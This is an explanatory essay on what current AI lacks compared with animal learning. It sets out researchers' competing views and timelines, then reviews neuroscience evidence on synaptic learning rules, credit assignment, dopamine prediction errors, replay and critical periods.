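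How can Sutton live with one bit per attempt? Part of his answer is a method he published in 1988, temporal-difference learning, which doesn't wait for the final result. The learner keeps an estimate of how well things are going and corrects it at every step:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

Sutskever said that value functions did not play a prominent role in current training. He expected this to change, although he thinks they make learning faster without making anything new possible. A value function is a running estimate of future success, which lets a program learn before it receives any reward. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 60% chance of winning, then loses a piece and now estimates 30%. With a step size of 0.1, it moves its estimate for the earlier position a tenth of the way, from 60% to 57%, and becomes slightly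 less likely to choose that position again.

Bits also differ in value. LeCun's own design, JEPA, discards most of the detail in a video, so his bit count is a poor measure of useful information. A reward carries little information, but all of it concerns what the system is supposed to achieve. LeCun can reply that a learner has to know a good deal about the world before it can learn anything from one bit of reward, and that trial and error is slow and dangerous outside games and proof checkers. Silver and Sutton accept some of this, since they also want agents that predict the consequences of their actions. The two sides agree about world models more than LeCun's cake analogy suggests. They disagree mainly about whether a machine should build a world model before it has a goal or as a means of pursuing one.

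Silver has left DeepMind to test his side of the argument at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at around a billion dollars, close to what AMI Labs raised.

### Marblestone and Byrnes: what evolution built in

Silver and Sutton would build rewards from measurements, such as heart rate and hours of sleep for an agent that helps somebody get fit, and adjust how these are combined when the user complains. Animals inherit their rewards, and Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs Convergent Research, an organisation that backs brain mapping, thinks this inheritance is what AI has overlooked. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he writes that AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but that training signals remain "deeply underexplored".

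Engineers like simple objectives, such as predicting the next piece of text. Marblestone suspects that the brain has a great many objectives, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages, so that together they work as a curriculum. This would help explain how the genome can guide learning even though it is too small to list the strength of every synapse. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits in all. By LeCun's count a brain has 10^15 synapses, which leaves less than one bit for every 100,000 of them. But a rule such as "flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards you" takes so little space that a thousand like it would fit easily.

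Marblestone takes much of his picture from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. He puts more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, its wrinkled outer layer, in the first group. He calls this group the Learning Subsystem and says its first outputs are random and useless. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains instincts specified by the genome and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning part. Byrnes argues that squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, but that the steering part rewards squirrels for burying nuts and people for gaining status.

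This raises a problem that Sutskever told Patel he could not solve. A person can feel ashamed of a mistake in front of an admired scientist, yet the genome cannot contain the idea of a scientist, or know which neurons will come to represent it. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns the connection, and Marblestone explains how with a spider:

1. Something small and dark runs towards a child. A crude visual system in the steering part detects it, and the child flinches.
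2. A predictor elsewhere in the brain learns to anticipate the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just beforehand.
3. If the cortex has formed a concept of spiders, the neurons for that concept turn out to be useful for the prediction, so their connections to the predictor grow stronger.
4. Later somebody says "there's a spider on your back". The same neurons become active, the predictor responds, and the child flinches without having seen anything.

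Byrnes thinks that hundreds or thousands of such predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, may link inborn reactions to learned ideas. His division fits a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect the genome to do most of its detailed wiring. But Marblestone admits that the theory's details are far from validated.

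Marblestone and Byrnes have a similar picture of the brain but disagree about which unknown matters most. Marblestone expects the brain's reward signals to explain much of how people learn so much from so little. Byrnes thinks intelligence needs only a few of these signals, such as curiosity and perhaps an inborn interest in faces and speech, and needs them mostly early in training. He studies the others because they may explain why people care about one another, and he wants future AI to care about others too. He thinks ability comes mainly from the cortex ("I think the cortex is the secret sauce", he wrote in the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1*), and nobody knows how the cortex learns.

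LeCun is closer to both of them than his emphasis on self-supervised learning suggests. His 2022 position paper proposes a fixed "intrinsic cost", which serves the role of pain and hunger, and a critic that learns to predict it. Marblestone says much of his view of the cortex, as a machine that can predict any part of its input from any other, is extremely similar to what LeCun would say.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden jump

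Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, agrees with LeCun that LLMs will never reach human-level AI, but concludes, alarmingly, that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains to be discovered. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar repeating units, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. When engineers have a learning algorithm like that, he argues, they won't need to adapt it to each job, because it will learn how to do the job on its own.

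He expects the discovery to take "probably 5 to 25 years", but he thinks going from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most two years and up to 30 person-years of research. He argues that LLMs became useful early because they could imitate what people had written. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding without that imitation, so nearly all the work would be done by the time it impressed anyone. Making it faster and larger and copying it would then take it well beyond human ability.

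Byrnes also thinks training would need a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten data-centre chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations a second, could do that in just over three weeks. LeCun's basic estimate, however, is that a brain performs about 10^25 operations in 30 years, 500 times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes must therefore believe that most of what LeCun counted is unnecessary for learning. If Byrnes is wrong, the breakthrough would need a large data centre, and governments would have a much better chance of noticing it.

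Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a weak version of the new method would come first, probably on a huge cluster and perhaps combined with LLMs. He wrote that the core of an LLM could be explained in 30 pages, yet it still took years of work to get to today's models. Go programs likewise took many years to pass through the range of human skill. Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small useful steps, so the brain's method should divide into pieces that are useful separately. Byrnes answered that pieces that don't outperform LLMs will attract little notice. He may be right about that, but it doesn't show that the remaining pieces would take only 30 person-years.

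His post is out of date in one respect. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to show that a simple idea can resist discovery for a long time. He also predicted that LLMs would remain research tools, like search engines, and would not become autonomous researchers. Seventeen months later, Claude did much of the work of proving the hypothesis. A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, but researchers can at least test whether it learns. LLMs now seem quite likely to do much of the work of finding their replacement, if there is one.

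Byrnes hopes nobody finds the missing piece soon, because he thinks nobody knows how to make a system built with it safe. He has also argued that finding it does not require a complete account of the brain. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he compares what engineers need to knowing how to train an image recogniser, which is far easier than understanding everything a trained one has learned.

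### Poggio: machines that work without a theory

Tomaso Poggio, who has studied vision and learning at MIT for more than four decades, thinks AI has working technology but lacks a theory that explains it. He compares the present to the period between Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 and James Clerk Maxwell's equations of the 1860s, when engineers built telegraphs, motors and generators without knowing what electricity was.

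LeCun uses the history of aviation to argue that engineers need principles before they can succeed. Poggio's history suggests the opposite, since a working technology can spread for 60 years before anyone explains it. But some technologies did have to wait for theory, such as radio, which nobody set out to build until Maxwell's theory had predicted radio waves.

Poggio has a candidate for part of the explanation. Learning a function of many inputs ought to be hopeless. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs with error e, a network needs a number of weights that grows roughly as

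(1/e)^(d/m)

where m measures how smooth the function is. With eight inputs, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, that is 10^8, or 100 million. But suppose the function combines its inputs two at a time, then combines the results two at a time, and so on, as a knockout tournament does. That takes only seven small functions of two inputs each, and a deep network of matching shape needs about

(d − 1) × (1/e)^(2/m)

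weights, which here is 700. Poggio and three colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that any function a computer can calculate efficiently has a structure of this kind, and that a theory of deep learning has to include it.

This may well explain why deep networks can represent so much of the world, but it does less to explain how training finds the right small functions, or why a child finds them so quickly.

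### Karpathy and Hassabis: how many steps are left

Karpathy accepts that much is missing but sees it mostly as a list of engineering problems. In the October 2025 interview, he said AI agents lacked intelligence, handled images and computers poorly, and could not remember what somebody had told them. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and guessed that solving them would take about a decade.

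He also has the unusual view that models generalise poorly because they remember too much. People are bad at memorising, so they have to look for patterns, whereas an LLM can rely on text it has memorised. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion weights that can think and look up the facts it needs.

Karpathy doubts that animals are a useful model for engineers. Sutton had said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy replied that a newborn zebra runs within minutes, which it can't have learned from experience. He attributes this ability to evolution, which engineers can't rerun, so they imitate text from the internet instead. Byrnes's division of the brain suggests a partial reply to Karpathy, because the zebra's first steps could come from its steering part while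 most of its brain still has everything to learn.

He may already think his estimate of a decade is too long. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since. Researchers have also made progress on memory. In March, Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation could not teach a system to keep learning. A commenter replied with work from Sakana AI that turns a document directly into a change in a model's weights. A model can absorb a manual that way, but it is less clear whether it could build up the skills of a profession, where each lesson depends on the last.

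Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, said around the start of 2026 that human-level AI might need one or two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, alongside continued scaling. His list of gaps included continual learning, long-term planning and a better understanding of the physical world, and much of it overlapped with LeCun's. He also included scientific creativity, by which he means coming up with good questions or hypotheses as well as finding answers. He now expects human-level AI sooner than he did then.

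Hassabis expects one or two breakthroughs and LeCun expects "a few", so they nearly agree on the number. They differ far more about how long a breakthrough takes, which can't be worked out from a list of missing abilities.

### The same gap, different dates

Scott Alexander tries to put a number on the wait in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which assumes that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last comparable advance came t years ago, then

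chance of still waiting after x more years = t / (t + x)

The transformer came nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives the same chances within about five and 16 years. He adds that a new idea would spread faster this time, because companies already own the computers needed to scale it up.

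The rule is crude because it ignores everything researchers know about the problem and covers only a single advance, whereas LeCun says that nobody knows how many are needed. If several must come one after another, the odds for any given year drop considerably. But Alexander's main point still holds, that someone can agree with LeCun that LLMs are not enough and, without contradiction, expect human-level AI within five years or within fifty.

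| Researcher | What is missing | Is the brain the place to look? | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A better objective and a way for machines to organise their own learning | For principles, without copying its details | "Probably decades" for broad autonomous learning (2026) |
| Sutskever | Generalisation from little data | As proof that it is possible | 5 to 20 years (2025) |
| Sutton and Silver | Learning from experience, with rewards from the world | Animal behaviour more than brain tissue | They think the shift has begun (2025) |
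| Marblestone | The brain's many inborn training signals | Yes, by mapping it | Roughly 10 years, held loosely (2025) |
| Byrnes | The cortex's learning algorithm; for safety, the social instincts too | Yes | 5 to 25 years, then two at most to superintelligence (2025) |
| Poggio | A theory of why learning works | Alongside machines | No date |
| Karpathy | Memory, continual learning and a small "cognitive core" | Mostly no | About a decade (2025) |
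| Hassabis | One or two breakthroughs, plus scale | As one source of ideas | A few years (2026) |

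## How much is known about learning in the brain

Half a century of experiments bear on LeCun's second premise, that nobody knows the principles by which animals learn. Neuroscientists can describe in some detail how a single synapse changes, and they have a formula that fits much of what animals learn from reward. They know much less about how billions of small changes add up to a new skill, or what determines when an animal learns and from which experiences.

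### How a single connection changes

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest version of his rule is

change in weight = step size × activity of the sending cell × activity of the receiving cell

Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo reported an effect of this general kind in 1973. They anaesthetised rabbits and sent bursts of rapid pulses into the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The cells there responded more strongly for hours afterwards.

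Hebb's rule is biologically plausible because it uses only the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and both are available at the synapse. But it can't be the only rule, because on its own it can make weights grow without limit. Suppose the sending cell's activity is always 1, the receiving cell's activity equals the weight, and the step size is 0.1. The weight then grows by 10% with each repetition, and after 50 repetitions it is 117 times its starting value. The rule also strengthens whatever the cells happened to do, whether or not it helped the animal.

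Later experiments showed that timing matters. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo paired the spikes of rat hippocampal cells growing in a dish. If the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, the connection became stronger, and if it fired just after, the connection became weaker. Modellers often describe the strengthening with

change = A × e^(−delay / 20 milliseconds)

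where A is the largest possible change. A delay of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of A, 40 milliseconds gives 14%, and half a second gives practically nothing. That is awkward, because a rat that presses a lever may not get its food until a second or two later.

Three-factor rules deal with the delay by adding a chemical signal:

change = step size × trace of recent activity × chemical signal

The trace is a mark that joint activity leaves at a synapse, and it fades over seconds. If a chemical such as dopamine arrives before the trace has gone, the synapse changes. Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested this in 2014 in slices of mouse striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. Synapses grew only if dopamine arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after they had been active.

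Behavioural-timescale plasticity departs further from Hebb's rule. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described it in 2017 after recording from the hippocampus of mice running on a treadmill. Some hippocampal cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place. A cell with no such place could acquire one after a single plateau potential, a long electrical event in the dendrites, the branches where the cell receives signals. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a 2023 review, this kind of change needs no repetition, and the incoming signal can arrive seconds before or after the plateau. So a synapse can change even if the two cells it connects never fired together.

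In April 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama published a study in *Science* that complicates the search for a single learning rule. They tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as the mice learned. Synapses on basal dendrites, which are close to the cell body, grew stronger when they were active at the same time as the cell fired, much as Hebb expected. Synapses on apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the brain, grew stronger when they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses. When the experimenters kept the cells from firing, basal synapses strengthened less but apical ones were unaffected. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* reports that the result surprised the team, who now want to find out what a cell gains from using several rules at once. Ignacio Morgado, a psychobiologist who took no part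 in the study, told Science Media Centre Spain that the mechanisms are "more varied and complex than previously known".

Much of the older evidence about synapses comes from slices and dishes, where experimenters repeat exactly the same pulses. Activity in a living brain is irregular, so studies that watch synapses in living animals are valuable. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* (2022) calls it "one of the great unsolved questions in neuroscience" whether long-lasting changes occur when activity is irregular. That was probably too strong even then, since other researchers had seen synapses grow in living animals. But the worry is reasonable for timing rules in particular, because they depend on a spike travelling from the cell body back into the dendrites, which could signal to synapses there that the cell has fired. *Stochasticity in action potential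 backpropagation* (2026) collects recordings in which these spikes shrink on the way or never arrive, and in which the same spot on the same dendrite gives different results a few minutes apart.

### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

All of these rules use information that is available at or near the synapse. Backpropagation needs information from further away. For a neuron in the middle of a network, leaving aside a factor for how responsive the neuron is, it calculates

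error of the neuron = sum of (error of each neuron it feeds × strength of the connection to it)

Suppose a neuron feeds three others through connections of strength 0.5, −1 and 2, and their errors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Its own error is (0.5 × 0.2) + (−1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0) = 0, so its incoming connections should stay as they are, even though two of the neurons it feeds were wrong. If the second connection had a strength of +1, the error would be 0.2 and the incoming connections should change. As in the two-weight network, the right change depends on the strengths of the neuron's outgoing connections, and nobody has found a way for the incoming synapses to get that information.

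*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) discusses two more problems. First, backpropagation sends errors backwards through connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones. Neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, but not always, and where they do, something would have to keep the two strengths equal. Second, backpropagation needs outputs that vary smoothly, but real neurons send all-or-nothing spikes.

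A brain could avoid this difficulty by sending every neuron the same signal, such as a burst of dopamine after a success. Whittington and Bogacz report that such models learn slowly and do not scale to large networks. A rough calculation shows why. If n neurons vary independently and contribute equally to the result, each accounts for only 1/n of the variation in reward, so detecting its contribution takes on the order of n attempts, which is manageable for ten neurons but not for a billion.

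### What a brain might do instead

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the backward connections can be random, a method they called feedback alignment. It works even in the two-weight network, because the forward connections adapt to the arbitrary feedback. Suppose w1 starts at 0.5 and w2 at −0.5, and a fixed value of 1 replaces w2 in calculating the change to w1. At first w1 moves the wrong way, and the loss rises from 1.56 to 1.64. But the changes to w2 are still correct, and by the third step w2 is positive, so the fixed value now has the right sign. After ten steps the output is 0.998, close to the target of 1. However, when Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap and colleagues tried feedback alignment on ImageNet in 2018, it did far worse than backpropagation.

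Hinton and several colleagues have suggested that feedback in the brain nudges the activity of earlier neurons instead of sending errors backwards. The difference between those neurons' activity before and after the nudge takes the place of the error. Whittington and Bogacz explain how the timing rule could then change the connections. If feedback makes a neuron fire faster and faster, more of its spikes fall just after an incoming spike than just before it, so the connection strengthens. If the neuron is slowing down, the connection weakens. The drawback is that the brain would also need a signal that the right answer has arrived, because otherwise it would keep learning while it was only guessing.

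Predictive coding needs no such signal. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons respond to the mismatch. When the right answer appears at the output, the network settles into a compromise between its prediction and that answer. The error neurons then hold roughly the values that backpropagation would have calculated, and a Hebbian rule can use them to adjust the connections. Whittington and Bogacz cite a network of this kind that misread about 1.7% of handwritten digits, close to the error rate of ordinary networks of the same type. But the model pairs every error neuron with exactly one partner neuron, and nobody has found such pairs in the cortex.

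Song, Millidge and colleagues (*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, 2024) call the settling prospective configuration. They argue that it is a better method than backpropagation, not just a roundabout way to imitate it. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear.

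For example, the sight of the river might have the value 1 and excite a hidden neuron, which excites one neuron for sound and one for smell. All three weights are 1, so the bear predicts 1 for both, but the sound turns out to be 0. Backpropagation with a step size of 0.2 reduces both the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from it to the sound neuron to 0.8. The predicted sound drops to 0.64, but the predicted smell also drops, to 0.8, although it was already correct.

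Under prospective configuration, the hidden neuron's activity h changes before any weight does. Sight, sound and smell stay fixed at 1, 0 and 1, and h settles where the total mismatch is smallest:

total mismatch = (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The minimum is at h = 2/3. The smell neuron now has a mismatch too, because 2/3 is too low to account for the salmon, so the weight to smell increases while the other two decrease. With a step size of 0.5, the predicted sound drops to 0.65, about as far as before, but the predicted smell is still 0.93.

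In simulations, Song and colleagues' method learned faster than backpropagation when the network had to learn from each experience as it came, from few examples, or in a changing environment. They also found that it reproduces patterns in earlier experiments on people and rats. This evidence is indirect, because the experimenters were not looking for prospective configuration and other explanations may fit. If Song and colleagues are right, the brain's learning rule is better than backpropagation, contrary to Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation may be the better one.

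Another family of models puts the error inside the neuron. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, while signals from more advanced areas arrive at the apical dendrites. Local inhibitory cells learn to predict these top-down signals and cancel them, so what remains in the dendrite is

error = signal from above − local prediction of that signal

A large remainder triggers a burst of spikes, which changes the neuron's synapses. Each neuron therefore gets its own error without a partner neuron.

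Modellers disagree about whether this works in a brain with many areas. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) report in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that models with dendritic errors failed to scale beyond two areas in their simulations. They return to separate error neurons, but without strict pairs, and base the connections between areas on measurements of the macaque visual cortex. Two months later, *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) presented a dendritic model that learns complex image recognition across a hierarchy of areas. Since both models learn in simulation, we can't tell from that alone which one the brain resembles.

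### Looking for teaching signals in living mice

Experiments on credit assignment are hard because nobody knows which of a mouse's neurons should become more active for it to improve at a task. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by choosing which neurons controlled the task. They picked eight or ten neurons in the cortex of each mouse and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse received a drop of sugar water when the pattern reached the target. All six mice learned the task within two weeks.

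Francioni and colleagues compared the signal in each cell's apical dendrites with the signal near its cell body. As the pattern moved towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the cells that helped and relatively weak in the cells that hindered. When it moved away, this reversed. A single signal broadcast to all the cells would have affected both groups in the same way. These opposite signals appeared in all six mice. In other mice, the experimenters used light to switch on inhibitory cells that dampen the apical dendrites, and both the opposite signals and the learning disappeared.

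This is probably the best evidence so far that the cortex gives individual neurons their own teaching signals, but it is not evidence that the cortex runs backpropagation. The dendritic signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not the error itself, and Francioni and colleagues say the results could also fit a different method called target propagation. They do not know where the signals come from or whether they pass from one layer to the next. The signals may even be part of performing the task rather than instructions for changing synapses. They were also faint, and a computer could use them to predict whether an attempt would succeed with only 57% accuracy, when guessing would score 50%. Dampening the dendrites of so many cells may also have disrupted more than the teaching signal.

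Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, asked where the changes happen. Their mice controlled the position of a drinking spout with one neuron in the motor cortex. Within 40 attempts, that neuron's activity had risen 2.2-fold, while most of its neighbours changed little. Some researchers had argued that learning this fast must take place in areas that send signals to the motor cortex, because patterns of activity within it stay so stable. To check, Daie and colleagues stimulated small groups of neurons with light at the end of each day and measured how the others responded. Where two sets of neurons had become more active together, the influence of one on the other had tended to grow, which points to changes in the motor cortex itself. The relationship was very weak, accounting for less than half a percent of the variation,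 although the responses were noisy and the comparison covered about 82,000 pairings of a neuron with a stimulated group.

Other studies also find that dendrites have a special role in learning, but they differ on what it is. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) found that after mice learned to fear a sound, the apical dendrites in their auditory cortex responded to it more strongly, but the basal ones did not. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) found that apical dendrites and cell bodies in the frontal cortex of mice carried different information about movements and corrections as the mice learned.

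Even in the cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement, learning is less well understood than textbooks suggest. Each of its main cells receives a single "climbing fibre" that appears to carry an error signal, the closest thing in the brain to a separate teaching signal for each neuron. Yet *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019) describes a proposed learning rule for these cells' synapses that contradicts the accepted one, and notes that data on eye movements do not support the new rule.

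### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

A learning rule still needs an objective. The best-supported one in the brain is to predict reward, and the evidence for it concerns the reward prediction error:

d = r + g × V(next) − V(now)

This is the quantity in brackets in Sutton's temporal-difference rule, except that it includes g, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here r is the reward, and V(now) and V(next) are the animal's estimates of future reward before and after the reward. A positive d means things turned out better than expected.

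In a simple example, a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1, and g is 0.9. Both estimates, V(light) and V(tone), start at zero, and for simplicity each moves by the full value of d. On the first trial, nothing is surprising until the juice arrives, when d = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(tone) becomes 1. On the second trial, the tone gives d = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so V(light) becomes 0.9, and the juice gives d = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. On the third trial, the light is surprising and gives d = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the monkey cannot predict when it will come on. On the fourth trial, the juice does not arrive.

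| Trial | d when the light comes on | d when the tone sounds | d when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave as predicted by temporal-difference learning, a formula for learning from errors in predicting reward. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted juice and no longer at the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. Later work made the match more exact. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, dopamine responses in a task with several steps closely followed the rise and fall that the formula predicts. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome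 associations in mice* (2024) cites experiments that switched dopamine neurons on or off with light as evidence that the signal causes learning.

Sutton's method was nine years old when Schultz, Dayan and Montague connected it with the recordings. So in the case neuroscientists know best, the principle came from computer science before the brain data, which is roughly how LeCun expects progress to go.

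### The dispute since 2022

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued in *Science* that dopamine signals something else. In the standard account an animal looks forward from a cue and asks what will follow. In theirs, which they call ANCCR, it looks back from a reward and works out what caused it. Put simply, it calculates

association = how often the cue came before a reward − how often it came before any random moment

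Dopamine then marks an event as worth finding a cause for.

The two accounts make different predictions when an animal gets extra rewards. Suppose an odour comes before juice ten times, and the animal also gets juice ten times without the odour. Juice still follows the odour every time, so the odour is as reliable as before if the animal learns by looking forward from the odour. If it learns by looking back from the juice, the link is weaker, because the odour came first only half the time. Animals respond less to the odour after this treatment, which seems to favour looking back. Supporters of the standard account reply that the extra juice also makes time spent waiting more valuable, so the odour signals a smaller improvement.

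Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two accounts. Some mice got the extra juice without warning, and others got it after a second odour. The first odour precedes the same share of the juice in both cases, so on the backward-looking account both groups should lose interest in it about equally. The mice that got unannounced juice lost more interest, and Qian and colleagues concluded that animals look forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January 2026, argues that this conclusion is premature. If mice treat the two odours as versions of one signal, an odour still comes before every drop of juice in the second group, and the association survives. That may be right, but it requires an additional assumption about how mice group odours, which would need a separate test.

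Each side also has results that the other struggles to explain. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (February 2026) reports that the dopamine response to a cue appeared after about 25 trials in which experimenters withheld the reward, but the dip for the missing reward appeared only after about 107. In the usual version of the standard account, the two should develop together, or the dip should come first. A modified version, in which animals learn when a reward is due only after learning that it is coming, might explain the delay. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) makes a similar case based on the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes precedes a reward. Whether dopamine rises this way depends on the time between trials. The backward-looking account explains this without adjustment, while the standard account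 can match it only if g changes accordingly.

Part of the difficulty is that both sides often judge what an animal has learned by how much it licks in anticipation of a reward. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, from March 2026, argues that dopamine also drives the licking directly, which would make licking an imperfect measure of learning.

Other papers also challenge this theory. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) activated dopamine neurons in rats as they learned. If dopamine simply adds value, the cues that came beforehand should have become valuable in themselves, but they did not. The rats instead learned which event followed which, so dopamine may help animals build something like a world model. *Learning depends on the information conveyed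 by temporal relationships between events* (2024) starts from the rates of reward. If food comes every 10 seconds during a tone but every 100 seconds on average, the tone signals a tenfold increase in the rate of reward, and learning depends on that ratio.

*Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* sums up the state of the field fairly. It calls the link between dopamine and temporal-difference learning "one of the great triumphs of computational neuroscience" but describes the standard account as "under increasing strain". Researchers in the dispute agree that dopamine helps animals learn about rewards but disagree about what quantity it represents.

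### Does the cortex learn by predicting?

LeCun cares less about reward than about what animals learn by watching. Neuroscientists have suggestive findings about this kind of learning, but no formula as well supported as the one for learning from reward. Max and colleagues list responses to mismatches between expected and actual sensations in people, monkeys, mice and birds. In one study that Whittington and Bogacz describe, neurons in the visual cortex briefly became more active when what an animal saw did not match its movements. Whittington and Bogacz also cite a model that learned to predict the next frame of a video or the next moment of a sound recording. Its units came to respond to patterns over time much as cells in the visual and auditory cortex do.

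So prediction is quite likely one of the cortex's objectives. But a neuron that responds to surprise may only be drawing attention to something, without causing any learning. A review that Whittington and Bogacz quote found "no direct unequivocal evidence" that separate groups of neurons represent errors and predictions. And none of these findings shows whether the cortex predicts raw detail, as a video generator does, or an abstract summary, as LeCun's JEPA does.

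### Sleep, critical periods and what babies look at

Animals do some of their learning in their sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from the hippocampus of rats and found that cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later studies found that these cells replay whole sequences of places, many times faster than the rat ran through them. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which replay occurs, in rats resting after training in a maze. Those rats learned more slowly than rats that received the same pulses at slightly different moments, so replay, or something that happens along with it, contributes to memory. Some researchers have proposed that the brain replays the experiences most useful for future decisions, but there is no agreed account of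 how it selects them.

More is known about critical periods, the stretches of early life when experience has unusually large effects. Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for a few weeks, and most cells in the visual cortex stopped responding to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye did not have this effect. Takao Hensch and colleagues later found part of the mechanism. In mice that produce too little of an inhibitory chemical, the critical period does not begin, but a drug that strengthens inhibition can start it, even in adulthood. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues reopened the period in adult rats by dissolving a mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. Biologists can therefore turn one narrow kind of learning up and down. Dupoux and colleagues note that between 6 and 12 months, babies become better at the sounds of their native language and worse at foreign ones,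 but biologists can't say whether similar mechanisms control language learning.

Some of the developmental schedule seems to depend little on experience. Dupoux and colleagues point out that babies with hearing loss, like hearing babies, go through an early stage of vocal play. They also mention the idea that newborns' blurry vision and limited muscle control make the world simpler at first, which would amount to a built-in curriculum.

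Babies also choose some of what they learn from. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed sequences of events to seven- and eight-month-olds, who looked away soonest from events that were very predictable or very surprising. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson let 11-month-olds play with objects that had appeared to break the laws of physics. Babies who had seen a toy seem to pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen one seem to float tended to drop it, as if they were testing whether it was solid or would fall. These results fit the proposal by Dupoux and colleagues that a controller uses prediction error to direct learning. They don't show how a baby's brain measures surprise, or how it decides whether to explore, copy somebody or ask for help.

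### Which parts are unknown

| Part of learning | Established | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at one synapse | Several rules, which differ between and within neurons | How well results from slices apply to living brains | What the mixture of rules achieves |
| Credit assignment | Some cortical neurons receive signals suited to their own role, at least in mice | Whether these are teaching signals, and which model they fit | How the whole brain does it |
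| Objective | Dopamine helps animals learn about rewards | Whether it represents a prediction error | What the cortex learns to predict, and what other objectives it has |
| Organisation | Replay helps memory; critical periods open and close; surprise directs infants' attention | What replay is for | What coordinates the different kinds of learning |

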